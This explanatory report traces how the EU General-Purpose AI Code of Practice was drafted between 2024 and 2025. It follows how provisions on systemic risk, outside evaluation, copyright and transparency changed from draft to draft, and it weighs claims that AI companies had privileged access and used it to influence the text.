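# Drafting the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2024–2025

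## Why did the EU want a code of practice, and how was it to be written?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It sets out how companies that offer general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks and be built into many products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider". Thirteen independent experts (the drafters) wrote the Code in a little over nine months, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, organised the work.

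### What the Act asks of providers

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, which opened the drafting process in July 2024, outlines the duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of its model up to date and provide it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give information to "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model presents a systemic risk.

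Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, though the provider can contest this. Article 55 places further duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

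Article 55 sets these goals but does not specify which risks a provider should look for, how much testing is enough, or what to do with a bad result. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, technical rules that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the law. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why lawmakers did not take that route here. AI safety was a young field in which even basic risk management was not yet common practice. The duties would also apply twelve months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and standards take much longer than that to write. A code could bridge the gap, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes it as a way to show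 compliance until a standard exists. When the Code came out in July 2025, the Commission had not yet requested that standard.

### Where the idea came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal put no duties on general-purpose AI models beyond a broad call to cooperate. It regulated AI according to its use and was designed for narrow systems, such as programs that classify images. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the two bodies that had to agree on the law responded differently, though neither proposed a code. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend some of the rules for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems and settle the details later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on "foundation models", the usual name at the time.

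The proposal for a code came from France, Germany and Italy, which circulated a joint paper in November 2023 calling for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), they wanted codes of conduct instead of prescriptive duties, with no sanctions at first. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* adds that the rules would have been voluntary, but binding on any company that signed up. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed the change of course to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could cause the whole Act to fail. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, objected that "delegating is not the desired scenario", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations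 on AI*.

The Commission answered on 19 November with a compromise that kept binding duties in two tiers but added codes of practice. The idea had a legal text nine days later, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note preparing governments for the last round of talks. Its draft "Article E" already contained much of what became Article 56 of the Act. The Commission would "encourage and facilitate" codes and could invite providers to take part in drawing them up, while civil society organisations "may support the process". The distinction between taking part and supporting remained in the Act and later served to justify separate meetings for providers. Under the draft, adherence to an approved code would also have carried the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but the Act left this out.

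The final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission began on 6 December 2023, behind closed doors as usual. The negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose AI within the first 22 hours, and Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed. The duties stayed in the law, and the code that the three governments had proposed as a replacement for binding rules became a way of carrying out those duties.

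It is less clear whether the three governments deserve the credit. In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, Zenner and Kutterer say that Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, particularly pushed for codes and took the model from the EU's 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation. Kai Zenner had worked on the negotiations as head of office to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament (MEP). The two accounts are compatible. The governments may have demanded self-regulation and the Commission may have supplied a format it already knew, but this is a guess because there is no public record of the talks.

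The disinformation code was a mixed precedent. Many who audited its first version, from 2018, thought companies had promised the minimum. The Commission then pressed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and pushed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer say the AI Office used this experience as its blueprint.

Article 56 of the final Act required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force and three months before the duties applied. If a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead. This gave providers a reason to take part even though signing was voluntary.

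### From a closed plan to an open call

The AI Office did not initially plan an open process. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?* describes reports in the summer of 2024 that the Commission would leave the drafting to the providers and a consulting firm it had yet to choose. A group of MEPs, including Benifei, protested by letter. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) quotes their objection to a plan to "initially involve only interested providers", which in their view risked letting dominant companies define the practices "on their own terms". Breton replied that participation would be based on an open call, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (2024), published on 11 July, the same day as ANSA's report. Caroli also attributes the change, including the decision to appoint independent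 experts, to public and political pressure.

Consultants kept a smaller role. Euronews (2025) names them as two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. The July 2024 call describes their work as logistics and administration, such as consolidating comments.

### The planned rounds

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office published the call for participants, open until 25 August, and launched a public consultation on what the Code should contain. The consultation was open to anyone until 18 September and drew 427 submissions.

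The conditions for joining depended on the type of participant. Providers and other companies had to show that they operated, or planned to operate, in the EU. Civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations (rightsholders are authors, publishers, musicians and other copyright owners) had to be present in the EU and representative of the people they spoke for, so a single publisher or small campaign group was expected to work through an umbrella body. Academics and other experts took part as individuals and needed relevant expertise, but no link to Europe.

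The participants formed the "plenary", which first met online on 30 September. They could join any or all of four working groups, each covering a different part of the Code. The AI Office planned a first draft based on the consultation, then three rounds of comment and revision, and a closing plenary in April 2025.

The second round shows how this worked in practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its public page on the process, gives the dates:

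1. On 19 December 2024 the AI Office published the second draft and opened a survey for written comments.
2. In the week of 13 January 2025 each working group met to discuss its part.
3. In the week of 20 January the drafters held workshops with providers, and met the AI Board's subgroup on general-purpose AI.
4. On 27 January a plenary closed the round.

The provider workshops were closed to other participants. The first was held on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says the drafters would ask guiding questions, based partly on providers' consultation responses. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and the AI Office promised "high-level" minutes to all participants. Caroli predicted in November 2024 that the "true,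 unfiltered interactions" would happen in these workshops and make the rest of the process less relevant.

Member states' governments took part through the AI Board, on which each state has one representative. The Act also gives the Board a role in the adequacy assessment, the published finding on whether a code covers the legal duties. But the Board and its steering group on general-purpose AI took shape only towards the end of 2024, after drafting had begun, and the Board's influence on the text was mostly advisory. The AI Office had a much stronger position. It framed the consultation questions, selected the drafters, gave them legal advice and published each draft. It also kept control of the template for the public summary of training content, on which participants could only comment.

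The timetable slipped. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, more than two months after the statutory deadline.

### How many took part, and who they were

About 1,000 is the safer figure for participation, though published totals run from just under 1,000 to 1,400, mainly because they count different things. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the lowest, "nearly 1,000 attendees" at a single meeting on 30 September 2024. The Commission's process page has "nearly 1000" in one paragraph and "more than 1000 participants" in another, and its publication-day announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), has "over 1,000 stakeholders". The highest figure is in *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), from the European Parliament's research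 service, which cites the Commission for "nearly 1 400 participants" in the first round but gives no breakdown. That number is close to the kick-off attendance plus the 427 consultation submissions, a sum that would count many people twice, but it could also be the number who registered.

The mix of participants is less certain. The Commission's announcements list the types of participant but give no shares. Caroli reports that individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of participants at the kick-off, industry 21% and model providers 4%. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, a critical comment on the finished Code, gives civil society's share as 11% and industry's as "nearly half".

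The civil society figure is plausible, since Caroli's numbers leave roughly a tenth for everyone who was neither an expert nor a company. But the industry figure is about double hers, and leaving out the individual experts does not explain the difference, because industry's share would then rise above 60%. Caroli's figures deserve more weight because she ties them to a particular meeting, while the European Partnership for Democracy gives no source and does not explain whom it counted. Still, attendance is a poor guide to who wrote the comments or whose comments mattered.

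### The thirteen drafters

The Commission announced the drafters on the day of the kick-off: five chairs and eight vice-chairs.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, transparency (ELLIS Alicante Foundation); Alexander Peukert, copyright (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani, transparency (Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard, copyright (University of Ottawa) |
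| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative); Alexander Zacherl (independent, formerly UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind) |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal and Mila) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center, Berlin); Nitarshan Rajkumar (University of Cambridge) |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Stanford) | Markus Anderljung (Center for a New American Security); Anka Reuel (Stanford) |

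Working group 1 covered the duties of all providers under Article 53. The other three groups split Article 55 between them, so most of the drafters were writing rules for the handful of companies whose models present systemic risk. Group 2 had to list the risks and work out how to test for them. Group 3 covered technical safeguards, including cybersecurity, and group 4 covered companies' internal procedures, such as incident reporting. Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, was the best-known name on the list. Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament for ten years.

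Academics and other independent experts could volunteer to draft the code. The AI Office chose among them based on their expertise, their ability to run a large consultation, and their independence, which meant having no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. It also sought gender and geographic balance. The work was unpaid. Each drafter signed a declaration not to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval, which limits what outsiders can learn about how the drafters weighed the comments.

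Eight of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked at institutions outside the EU, in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, although ten were nationals of EU countries. Zenner and Kutterer had argued for such a mix shortly before the appointments. They wrote that many leading AI safety experts were based abroad, and that well-known international names would make it easier for non-EU companies to accept the code. They also expected the chairs and vice-chairs to have great influence as "de facto pen holders".

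That influence was a good reason to ask how the AI Office was choosing them. Kroet, in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, reports that three MEPs from different political groups, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, put the question to the Commission in writing the week before it announced the names. They also asked how the chairs could deliver an adequate text in so little time. The Commission had not replied by the time of the announcement. Because the names were not yet public when the MEPs wrote, their questions were about the procedure rather than any of the thirteen people.

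The drafters' freedom was the most unusual feature of the arrangement. In European standardisation bodies, the person who prepares the drafts must bring the group to consensus before a text can pass. In other fields of EU digital law, such as data protection, companies or their associations write the codes of conduct. The AI Office referred in its call to "common ground" and "reaching consensus", and promised a final text that would reflect the submissions "as far as possible". But the call included no vote, and the drafters could keep a rule that most participants opposed. The Act hardly provides for such a role, since Article 56 mentions independent experts only among those who may "support the process". The Commission evidently thought the method worked, because it used independent drafters again for a code on labelling AI-generated content (European Commission, *Commission publishes second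 draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

The call had provided for one chair to coordinate the work, consolidating the drafts and keeping the four groups consistent with one another. The AI Office never appointed anyone to that position, so each group's chairs were responsible for their own part of the text, and no chair was responsible for the Code as a whole.

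## What did each draft say, and what survived into the final Code?

The drafters published three drafts and a final text, each with a different structure.

| Version | Date | Form | Main units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | One document, 36 pages | 22 measures, divided into sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | One document, 66 pages | 21 commitments, with measures and performance indicators |
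| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents | 18 commitments, with measures |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters | 12 commitments, with measures |

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) was an outline because, the drafters said, they had lacked the time for detailed proposals. They added boxes of open questions, such as how to decide whether a risk is systemic. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 responses. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) was far more detailed and included notes giving the drafters' reasons for many of the changes. It drew 336 responses. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) consisted of a short main document and separate sections on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

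The third draft had 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 only for providers of models with systemic risk. The final Code keeps two for all providers but has only ten for systemic risk. The drafters folded most of the six dropped commitments into other commitments or into appendices, and some duties lost force. In the third draft, signatories (the providers that sign) committed not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the AI Office. In its final Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists non-retaliation only as one example of a "healthy risk culture", although EU whistleblower law still applies. Counting commitments therefore reveals little, and it is more useful to follow individual provisions from one version to the next. The texts do not show who brought about the changes.

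### Discrimination and other fundamental rights

The first draft listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; the automation of AI research; manipulation; and large-scale "illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". It also listed further risks that signatories "may identify", including privacy violations and surveillance.

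The second draft kept discrimination as one of five required risks and made automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight". The drafters narrowed the discrimination risk slightly to exclude lawful free expression and the intentional misuse of a model. But they gave other rights more weight by now requiring signatories to consider privacy violations, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images when looking for further systemic risks. The AI Office inserted a note that the lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines.

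The third draft dropped discrimination from the list of risks that signatories had to assess. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a comment by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), points out that privacy was also missing. The drafters had put risks to fundamental rights in a separate appendix and made assessing them optional. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) gives the appendix's title as "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks".

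The final chapter partly reversed this. Samwald and colleagues name four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types that include "Risks to fundamental rights". They "will draw upon" examples such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression.

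Signatories must carry out this search, but they decide whether the risks they find are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. A signatory could argue that discrimination fails the first condition because weaker models are biased too. It would have to describe its identification process in its report to the AI Office, so the office would at least see the reasoning. The final Code is looser on discrimination than the first two drafts but stricter than the third.

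A related rule, on reporting serious incidents, became stricter. The second draft directed signatories to focus on incidents "more feasible to identify" and did not include violations of fundamental rights among its examples. The final chapter requires signatories to report such a violation within 15 days of learning that their model was involved.

### Evaluation by outside experts before release

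Under the first draft, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The drafters did not define "sufficient", and they asked participants when such testing might be "counterproductive or unnecessary".

The second draft was clearer than the first but less strict. It required a signatory to use outside assessors for a particular risk only if the signatory could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A signatory that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why. In their note on the change, the drafters wrote that some participants wanted stricter rules and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which they would need an outsider's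 consent to release a model. The drafters replied that providers would be free to disagree with their assessors.

The third draft reversed the default by requiring signatories to obtain outside assessments before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The final chapter keeps this approach. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests, though the chapter allows two exceptions.

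The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model's benchmark scores must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not add materially to the risk. The signatory must know the reference model well, which in practice usually means choosing one of its own. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk process or have been on the market before the chapter was published. A company can therefore compare a new model with an older one that outsiders never tested. This exception is of little use for a flagship model, which normally outscores its predecessors.

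The second exception applies if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The final rule is stricter than the second draft's but narrower than the third's. The third draft called for outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final chapter requires only the evaluations. Outsiders test the model but do not have to review the company's wider reasoning about risk, and they cannot veto the model's release.

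The final chapter also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the model for testing after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. An indicator in the second draft would have allowed 60 days.

### Copyright checks on datasets from third parties

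EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not reserved that right. A provider that crawls the web itself can check for reservations. If it buys a dataset or downloads a free one, it depends on whoever collected the data to have checked.

Under the first draft, signatories would carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset. The draft also encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with reserved rights.

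The second draft was much stricter. Signatories would seek assurances about the data's copyright status, lawful access to it and compliance with the limits of the legal exceptions, and would "examine the plausibility of these assurances". If the assurances were insufficient, particularly for public datasets, signatories would make reasonable efforts to judge the data's legality from its description and random samples, but would not have to check every work.

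Little of this remained in the third draft. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, asked for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" only about whether the crawlers that gathered the data had followed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may take. Looking at the supplier's website could be enough.

The final Copyright chapter has no measure on third-party data. Lawyers at William Fry noticed the gap within days, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The Code does not require a company to check whether a third-party dataset was collected lawfully, but copyright law still applies, so a company that trains on an unlawfully collected one may be liable.

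### Output that infringes copyright

A model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them, for example when a user asks for a song's lyrics. One cause is overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely.

The first draft called for "reasonable downstream copyright measures" against infringing output. It encouraged signatories to avoid overfitting and to supply their models only to companies that promised to prevent repeated copying. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

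In the second draft, the drafters dropped the proposed promise from business customers, but they strengthened the technical duty to "best efforts to prevent an overfitting" and removed the exemption for smaller companies. Signatories would also ban copyright-infringing uses in their terms of service.

In the third draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard reduced "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts". The duty now covered only memorisation so extensive that the model "repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". Open-source providers no longer had to ban infringing uses.

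The final chapter is stricter again and drops the word "repeatedly". It requires technical safeguards against infringing output and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of service, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also notes. Open-source providers must tell users in the model's documentation that infringing uses are prohibited. Unlike the rules on third-party data, this provision ended up at least as demanding as it was in the first draft.

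### Performance indicators

A key performance indicator (KPI) would have given the AI Office a concrete way to check whether a signatory had carried out a measure. The first draft described KPIs as the lowest level of the Code, below measures and sub-measures, but left them to be written later.

The second draft had dozens of key performance indicators (KPIs), which the drafters described as preliminary. Some were deadlines, such as giving outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. Others concerned documents, such as a list of the piracy websites that a signatory's crawlers avoided. One measured the percentage of commitments for which a company had written procedures, with a target of 100%. A company could have met that target with poor procedures, so not every KPI would have been a useful test.

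The drafters removed them all in the third draft, writing that they had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". They moved some of the content into the measures. For example, Peukert and Castets-Renard kept the requirement that a copyright policy be a single document.

The final Code has no KPIs either, though some of its measures contain figures. For instance, a signatory must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation. But much depends on words such as "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". This makes the final Code looser than the second draft, because the AI Office has fewer fixed criteria for judging a company.

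### What the Transparency and Copyright chapters require

These two chapters apply to all providers. The Transparency chapter contains a single commitment, on the documentation that the Act requires. Its main tool is the Model Documentation Form. The transparency section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) introduced the form so that companies could record everything "in a single place". The form replaced a long table in the earlier drafts and covers much the same information: the model's design and size, its intended uses and licence, how it was trained and on what data, and the computing power and energy used in training.

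The Copyright chapter also has a single commitment, on the copyright policy. Most of its measures concern web crawling. Signatories may not bypass paywalls or similar barriers, and they must keep their crawlers away from piracy sites. To define these sites, the first draft pointed to the Commission's watch list, and the second referred to "widely known websites". The third draft and the final chapter rely on the findings of courts and public authorities in Europe, which gives companies more certainty but leaves out sites that no court or authority has ruled on.

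Every version of the Code, including the final one, requires crawlers to follow robots.txt. Only a website's owner can edit that file, so a photographer whose picture appears on someone else's site cannot use it to reserve rights. Signatories must therefore also respect other machine-readable signals, such as metadata attached to the work, if these are recognised standards or widely used.

Each signatory must set up a contact point where rightsholders can complain. In the second draft, they could complain about the unauthorised use of their works. From the third draft onward, complaints had to be about a breach of the signatory's commitments under the Code.

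### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

This chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will manage these risks. Before releasing a model, it must then complete a four-step cycle, as Samwald and colleagues set out:

1. **Identify.** The signatory lists the systemic risks, including the four required ones, and develops scenarios of how each could cause harm.
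2. **Analyse.** It tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could.
3. **Decide.** It compares the results with criteria it has set in advance and adds a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. **Mitigate.** If a risk is not acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the cycle. Until the risk is acceptable, it must withhold the model, restrict it or take it off the market, as necessary.

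During development, the signatory runs lighter tests at points it has chosen. It must repeat the full cycle if it has reason to believe its earlier conclusion no longer holds.

The third step leaves companies the most freedom. For each of the four required risks, a signatory must set its own measurable levels, defined mainly by what a model can do, and explain how those levels keep the risk acceptable. In the second draft, the drafters wanted a scale that was comparable across companies "where possible", but the final chapter does not call for one.

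Security changed in a similar way. The third draft required security for unreleased models at least equivalent to "SL3", a level defined by the research organisation RAND. Under the final chapter, each signatory sets its own security goal, but the goal must at least cover insiders as well as outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

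The signatory explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which includes its test results, its safeguards and any available reports from outside evaluators. The first draft would have had signatories send such reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to". The final Code sets the deadline at the day of release, but a signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim version without delay. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed.

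Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The first draft would have required companies to publish their frameworks and reports, with sensitive passages removed. The final Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

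## Did AI companies have better access, and did they weaken the text?

Model providers had better access to the drafters than any other group. It is harder to tell whether they used it to weaken the Code, because some provisions changed as companies had asked while others became stricter against their wishes. The drafters signed confidentiality declarations that limit what they can explain about these decisions.

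### Access to the drafters

Most of the evidence about access comes from a joint investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published at the end of April 2025. They interviewed insiders, some anonymous, and saw confidential papers that companies had sent to member states' governments. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, but other accounts confirm much of what they found about the meetings.

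According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations as participants but invited only providers to the provider workshops. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Insiders said the AI Office did not send out the minutes it had promised to all participants.

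The other 350 or so organisations could attend working group meetings and plenaries but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online platform, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, though insiders said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. A few participants could speak, and MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* puts the number at ten preselected speakers per meeting. They had to apply for a slot before they had seen the document under discussion.

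Deadlines for comments were short for everyone, but civil society groups often had only one or two people to follow the whole process. They had long asked for a workshop of their own. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, told the investigators that the groups got one after the third draft, when the organisers "told us there would only be minor changes possible". MediaLaws, however, states that civil society never had a dedicated workshop. Van der Geest's account is more convincing because it includes what the organisers said, and a critic of the process had little reason to invent a concession. On either account, providers had several workshops.

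The Commission denied favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that everyone had an equal chance to take part, "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to accept, since the Commission itself had announced workshops only for providers.

Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the work on copyright, offers a better defence of the providers' access. He points to Article 56(3) of the Act, which lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice", while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". He also argues that only providers can sign the code and have to carry out the duties, and that they know best how their technology works. He adds that anyone could ask the chairs for a meeting.

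These are good reasons to talk to providers separately, but they do not explain the missing minutes or the late workshop for civil society. Article 56(4) also directs the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes that take "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties". A company with a large policy team can make more use of the chance to ask for a meeting.

Peukert's own records allow a partial check. The AI Office encouraged one-to-one meetings, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, an article about his role. Peukert kept a public diary of his meetings because he saw a risk of undue influence and of damage to reputations. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries from November 2024 to June 2025. Six are talks at conferences and universities. The other 28 break down as follows:

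| Type of organisation | Meetings |
|---|---|
| AI companies | 9 |
| Rightsholders | 5 |
| Academics | 4 |
| Governments | 4 |
| Trade associations | 2 |
| Campaign groups and think tanks | 2 |
| Not identified | 2 |

AI companies account for about a third of these meetings, although providers made up only 4 or 5% of participants. The gap between AI companies and rightsholders was widest between the second and third drafts, when Peukert met six AI companies (OpenAI, Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Midjourney) and two rightsholders (Getty Images and the German news agency dpa). In the same period, the drafters cut back the copyright checks on third-party datasets. After the third draft, each group had three meetings. But the diary covers only one of the thirteen drafters, and the pattern may just reflect who asked for meetings.

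### The consultants

The three organisations that supported the AI Office also had ties to providers. In 2023 Microsoft chose Wavestone to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave the firm a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) had Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business among its corporate members. Corporate members pay CEPS €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can comment on its research priorities.

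Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants did mostly administrative work, which included reviewing or summarising written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have mattered, because the drafters had only a few weeks to read hundreds of responses, but the investigators give no example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be "problematic from a political, democratic or representative point of view".

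In May 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports their argument that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a commercial interest in the rules. No outcome has come to light. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes three open inquiries on AI in 2026. None is about the consultants, though one concerns the Code. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* explains that this inquiry arose from a complaint by a member of the European Parliament about the reporting of energy consumption.

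### What companies asked for and what they got

Corporate Europe Observatory's main evidence of influence concerns discrimination. In their confidential papers, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The drafters made it optional in the third draft. The investigators conclude that the companies "got their way".

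The identical wording shows that the two companies used a common text, which they may have written together or taken from a trade association. It does not show that the drafters acted on it. The fact that the change came after the request is only weak evidence of influence, because the drafters received hundreds of comments on each draft and other participants may have made the same point. The drafters could also have made the change because discrimination arguably does not meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, or because the AI Office doubted whether the Code should list risks at all.

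A fairer test also counts the requests that failed. The Google and Microsoft papers contain several requests, as does *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper from the German parliament's lobby register about the second draft. The table shows whether the drafters followed five of them.

| Request | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Make discrimination an optional risk | Yes | Partly |
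| Require only "reasonable efforts" to check third-party datasets | Yes | Yes, and no measure remains |
| Require only "reasonable efforts" to respect opt-outs | No ("best efforts") | No (full compliance) |
| Drop mandatory outside risk assessments | No (stricter than before) | Partly (outside testing, with exceptions) |
| Cut back performance indicators | Yes | Yes |

The opt-outs in the third row are machine-readable signals other than robots.txt. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the final rule on them is stronger than the third draft's.

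Companies got much of what they wanted, particularly on third-party data, but not everything. Copyright mattered greatly to them. In a paper for the Swedish government, the lobby group Business Europe called copyright the code's "make or break" chapter. A non-profit representative told the investigators that industry resisted the copyright rules far more than those on outside evaluation. Google and Microsoft objected that the dataset checks would "reverse the burden of proof".

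Industry reactions were also mixed. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech lobby group, was less satisfied. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the CCIA thought the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but made the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs worse.

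### Pressure from the other side

Lawmakers also pressed for changes. On 25 March 2025, current and former members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said the negotiators had never intended. Brando Benifei, the first signatory, met the AI Office's experts the same day and came away optimistic, according to Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, welcomed the letter's suggestions. The final Code again required signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights. The timing is as consistent with influence by the lawmakers as the earlier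 change is with influence by Google and Microsoft.

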